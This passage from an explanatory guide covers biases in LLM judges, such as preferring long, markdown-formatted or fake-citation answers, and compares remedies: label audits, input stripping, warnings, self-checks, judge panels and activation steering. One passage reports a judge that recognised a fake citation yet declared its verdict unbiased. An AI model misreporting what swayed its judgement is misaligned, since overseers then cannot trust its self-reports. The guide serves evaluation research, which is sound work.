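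The method still leaves most of each judge's behaviour unexplained. Only 18 of the 32 features had a description that passed the fourth step. Using all 32 to predict the verdicts gave an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. (AUC is the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) A neural network trained directly on the verdicts reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of its features had a usable description.

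The findings on specialised advice, including GPT-5.1's preference for longer and more formal academic answers, are less secure. On legal questions, GPT-5.1 was more cautious than Reddit users about lawsuits and surveillance, and it disliked automated replies that pointed to outside resources, which the users appeared to rate highly. But GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit users only about 30% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Either opposite tastes or a processing mistake that reversed the human labels could explain that figure. I suspect a mistake is possible because it would be odd for forum users to like automated replies so much. If the labels were reversed, these comparisons with people would change direction.

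The shop has neither 27,000 pairs nor a judge that compares answers. It could more easily have a language model guess at features and then test the guesses, as Arcuschin and colleagues do. Their model reads 30 inputs, without seeing any decisions, and lists features that might matter. For each feature, it writes one version of an application with the feature and one without, and a statistical test checks whether the decisions differ. This method found preferences that earlier manual studies of the same tasks had missed, including ones about Spanish fluency and formal writing. Most effects were only 3 to 5 points, so the tests used between 766 and 2,500 applications.

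*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's mistakes to find biases nobody has listed. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in a pair to exploit a known bias. If the judge then prefers that answer, it has to explain its choice at length, and the teacher checks the explanation for signs of other biases. The teacher tests each suspected bias by rewriting the worse answers in JudgeBench to exploit it and seeing whether the judge makes more errors. The explanations only need to suggest possible biases, because each one is tested before it is accepted.

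The search found 48 biases in a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 27 in the 7-billion version and 19 in the 14-billion version. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger judges have fewer biases. But they counted any rise in the error rate, even a small one, as a bias. The smallest judge was already wrong 48.6% of the time, close to guessing, so its error rate could easily rise by chance.

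### An audit of the labels a team already has

A team with labelled examples can check for uneven accuracy without any new labels. The shop's judge caught 44 of the 50 missed hand-overs in the test set. A program measures the length of the assistant's replies in those 50 conversations and splits them in half (the numbers are invented):

| Assistant's replies | Failures | Caught | TPR | 95% interval |
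|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25 | 25 | 100% | 87–100% |
| Long | 25 | 19 | 76% | 57–89% |
| All | 50 | 44 | 88% | 76–94% |

The overall 88% doesn't match the rate in either half. If length were unrelated to the misses, all six would fall in the same half only about 2% of the time.

The gap matters as soon as the assistant's style changes. Suppose an update turns all short replies into long ones, while the true failure rate stays at 7.5% and the TNR at 92%. The shop corrects the flagged share for the judge's errors, using the overall TPR of 88%:

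| Replies | Flagged | Corrected with the overall TPR | Corrected with the group's own TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 14.9% | 8.6% | 7.5% |
| All long | 13.1% | 6.4% | 7.5% |

The reported failure rate falls by a quarter although nothing has improved. Using each group's own TPR removes the error, but 25 failures are too few to estimate a TPR precisely. Across the 95% interval for the TPR on long replies, the corrected failure rate ranges from 6.3% to 10.5%.

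The good conversations need the same check, and it matters more for them. The judge wrongly flagged four of the 50 in the test set. If one of those had short replies and three had long ones, the TNR would be 96% for short replies and 88% for long ones. With a TPR of 88% for both, the same update would move the corrected rate from 2.9% to 12.1%. A three-to-one split of four false alarms is no evidence of a real difference, so the shop would have to label more good conversations to find out whether there is one. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise concludes that false alarms dominate the error in content moderation when violations are rare.

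Epidemiologists have studied this problem since the 1950s under the name differential misclassification, and *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the idea to judges.

The developer can repeat the split for any feature that code can measure, such as the number of turns, bullet points or the customer's language. Testing ten features at the usual 5% level gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so a p-value of 2% is only a reason to look further. With 25 failures in each half, the audit would usually miss a gap as large as 95% against 80%. The split can't show that length is the cause, although the shop's padded conversations had already suggested that it was. The developer can also read the six misses, but if they change the judge because of them, the final check needs a new test set.

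### Changing what the judge reads

The surest way to stop the labels in Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment from affecting the judge would be to leave them out, since a judge can't react to something that isn't in its prompt. A team should likewise remove model names, author names and dates that are irrelevant to the question. This takes a few lines of code and adds nothing to the cost of a verdict.

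Shortening the answer before the judge grades it can also help. In *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions in Korean, an LLM judge agreed with people 92.1% of the time when it was given only the final answer, which a program had extracted, and 74.2% of the time when it was given the full response. The gap was largest for models that reason at length, whose responses sometimes ended without a clear answer. This method suits exam questions, but for a maths tutor it would remove much of what the judge is supposed to grade.

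Formatting is easy to strip, and Soumik recommends making it uniform before judging because most of the judges in that study strongly preferred markdown. None of the strategies in the study did this, so its effect on agreement with people is unknown. Stripping can remove useful structure when the layout carries meaning. A table of delivery prices becomes a string of numbers, and eight steps for resetting a device are harder for a customer to follow without a numbered list.

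### Warnings and second thoughts

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence telling the judge what to ignore. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, an October paper from the bank Capital One, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared this instruction with a self-check, in which the judge checks its verdict for signs of the bias and then decides again. They tested seven biases on three judges, with 500 cases each. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for three of the biases.

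| Judge | Misleading feature | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Invented citations | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| | Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| | Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Invented citations | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| | Formatting | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| | Length | 95.0 | 94.4 | 95.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Invented citations | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |
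| | Formatting | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |
| | Length | 76.4 | 75.4 | 91.6 |

The warning worked well against invented citations but did not help against formatting. Across all seven biases, the self-check improved 20 of the 21 combinations but added two steps per verdict. Many of the gains were tiny. For example, Claude improved on formatting by four cases in 500.

Judges are bad at reporting what sways them, and the self-check often failed on citations. Claude initially got 106 cases wrong and corrected 28 of them after checking itself, compared with 62 with the warning. Typically it recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still declared its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Where the self-check did help, the reason may simply be that the judge looked at the problem again. The length test used school maths problems, so reconsidering one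 gave the judge another chance to do the sum. Yin and colleagues tried a version that asked about "any systematic bias" without naming one, which helped less with length (94.8%), but they didn't test one that simply asked the judge to think again.

The tests for citations and formatting also can't detect overcorrection. The wrong answer always had the misleading feature and the right answer never did, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100% on the citation test. Good answers often cite sources in real use, so a warning that makes a judge distrust all citations would seem to work in the test but make its real judgements worse. The instruction to disregard length may have had a similar effect in Lukassen and colleagues' padding test.

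### Swapping the order, rubrics and step-by-step analysis

Soumik compared several remedies on the same five judges. One ran each comparison in both orders and called a tie if the verdicts disagreed. Another gave the judge a rubric with five general criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. A third made the judge analyse the answers step by step, and a fourth combined all three. The table shows the change in agreement with the human labels, in percentage points. The first figure in each cell is for 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, and the second is for about 200 from LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially attractive.

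| Judge | Both orders | Rubric | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.8 / −4.0 | +2.0 / 0.0 | +7.2 / +13.0 | +11.5 / +4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +4.7 / −1.5 | +2.0 / +2.0 | +2.0 / +3.0 | +7.5 / +1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 / −6.5 | +2.2 / −8.0 | +1.0 / +4.0 | +4.5 / −13.0 |
| GPT-4o | +1.5 / −11.1 | −1.0 / −1.5 | +0.4 / +3.0 | +0.7 / −8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.7 / −7.5 | 0.0 / +0.5 | +0.2 / 0.0 | −0.5 / −7.0 |
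| Calls per verdict | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The combined strategy gave the largest gain on MT-Bench, 11.5 points for Claude. Claude also had the most room to improve, since it started at only 58% agreement with people. No strategy significantly helped GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro on that benchmark. After a correction for 20 comparisons, three gains remain significant: Claude's with step-by-step analysis, and Claude's and Flash's with the combined strategy. The paper mentions two in some places and three in others, but its p-values support three. Flash with the combined strategy had the highest agreement, 71%, and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison.

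A judge can agree with people more often and still keep its hidden preferences. With the combined strategy, Claude's agreement with people rose by 11.5 points, but its preference for markdown also rose, from 0.68 with the plain prompt to 0.73, on the scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing markdown. Step-by-step analysis lowered the score to 0.49, which is still a strong preference. A team that wants to reduce a particular preference has to measure it again after the change.

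Judging in both orders did badly on LLMBar partly because every pair there has a better answer, so a tie always counts as wrong. When a judge's choice changes with the order, a single call would still be right half the time. A team that sends such ties to a person would lose only that person's time.

Correcting for position can also expose another preference. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, averaged the two orders instead of declaring ties. For 50 open-weight judges, this raised accuracy on seven of eight benchmarks, but on the hardest part of LLMBar it lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 45.6%, which is worse than guessing. The judges' preference for one position had been partly hiding their preference for longer answers. The shop's hand-over judge reads one conversation at a time, so it has no order to swap.

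The weak results for rubrics concern a general rubric, unlike the specific safety rubrics that helped in Jayarao and colleagues' experiment.

### Several judges

If different models make different mistakes, a vote among them should cancel the mistakes out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. They had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had labelled. The value of the panel depends on how strongly the judges' errors correlate. For *k* judges with an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes is roughly

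*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) · φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Three such judges would provide 1.7, so the other six add half a vote in total. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of items, the best member was more accurate than the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

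A team needs human labels to know which judge is best, but without them it can at least use a panel to avoid relying on a bad one. Panels can also do better than Kohli found. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. These were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each of the judges individually. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from another family helps more than adding another prompt.

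Voting can't remove a preference that the judges share. If all nine like bold type, they will agree on the answer with bold type, and the agreement will look like evidence of quality. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, a November paper, prove for a simple model of judging that no number of verdicts on ordinary answers can separate the two explanations. Their remedy uses controlled pairs. A program or a language model rewrites some answers so that only the surface changes, and every judge scores both versions. The method first shrinks the part of the judges' scores that moves with the rewrites. It then weights the judges to maximise

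variation of the combined score across answers ÷ (its average squared change under the rewrites + a penalty on large weights)

If adding bold type raises one judge's scores by two points but doesn't change another's, the second judge gets more weight, as long as it still distinguishes between answers.

The method beat the best existing way of combining the same judges on 11 of the 12 datasets tested, using panels of 11 or 20 small open models. Accuracy on pass/fail and preference tasks rose by 2.2 points on average and 5.3 at most, and errors on numeric scores fell by 7.4% on average and 26.8% at most. The experiments used 32 pairs for each type of rewrite, though eight gave most of the gain on numeric scores. Choosing the method's settings requires human labels, even though the pairs themselves don't need any. Shin and Sala didn't compare the panels with one strong judge, which many teams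 would find simpler.

The method also depends on rewrites that don't change an answer's quality. In one test, the original answer said that night and day occur because the Earth rotates. The "beautified" version added bold type and an emoji, but also explained that the side facing the Sun has daylight. A method that learns to ignore the differences between these answers will also ignore the better explanation.

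### Correcting the figures or the model's internals

Statistical adjustment corrects the totals without changing the individual verdicts. Examples include the group-by-group correction in the shop's audit and holding length fixed in a regression. To compare two systems, Fiedler recommends PPI++ with separate labels for each, provided the judge is reasonably accurate on both and its Youden's J is nearly the same for both. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that significance tests corrected with prediction-powered inference kept their false-alarm rate at the intended level on real judges' scores.

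Adjustment doesn't raise the cost of the judge's calls, but the labels it needs cost extra, and the resulting estimate may be too imprecise to use. In the case study in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, the correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but the interval was too wide for the estimate to replace direct human ratings of the pairs. Adjustment also doesn't correct the judge's verdicts on individual cases. The shop can estimate how many customers with long replies missed their hand-over, but the judge still won't identify them.

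A team that runs an open-weight model itself can also use the model's internal activations. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, recorded a judge's activations with and without a misleading feature, such as a note that most reviewers disliked the answer. Each type of bias shifted the activations in a consistent direction, and subtracting that direction while the model ran restored its original scores. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on judges' activations and human labels. On the hardest part of LLMBar, it was right 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' own verdicts. Much of that accuracy came from surface features, since choosing the shorter answer scores 79.9% there, but the classifier still reached 68.6% with those features removed. It had no advantage on two tasks in which the judge scored single answers against a rubric, which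 is closer to what the shop does.

### When the feature should count

Most of these remedies are designed to eliminate a feature's effect on the judge's scores, but the baseline is still the manager's own preference. A judge of helpfulness should mark long replies down about as much as the manager does. If a remedy removes this penalty, the judge no longer reflects something the manager cares about.

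Length shouldn't matter when judging hand-overs. The shop's prompt already includes that instruction, but it evidently isn't enough, so the developer tries hiding the assistant's replies from the judge, which stops padding from affecting the verdict. The judge now reads only the customer's messages and decides whether the customer asked for a person or reported an injury. Code checks the log for a transfer and allows the assistant one reply before it to get the order number.

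On the development set, this version catches 46 of the 50 failures, one fewer than before (the numbers are again invented). In all four misses, the assistant had offered to fetch a colleague and the customer had written only "yes please", which is unclear without the offer. The developer restores the last sentence of each reply, where such offers usually come, and the judge catches 49. That sentence could still influence the judge, so the developer has to repeat the padding test, this time with the filler at the end.
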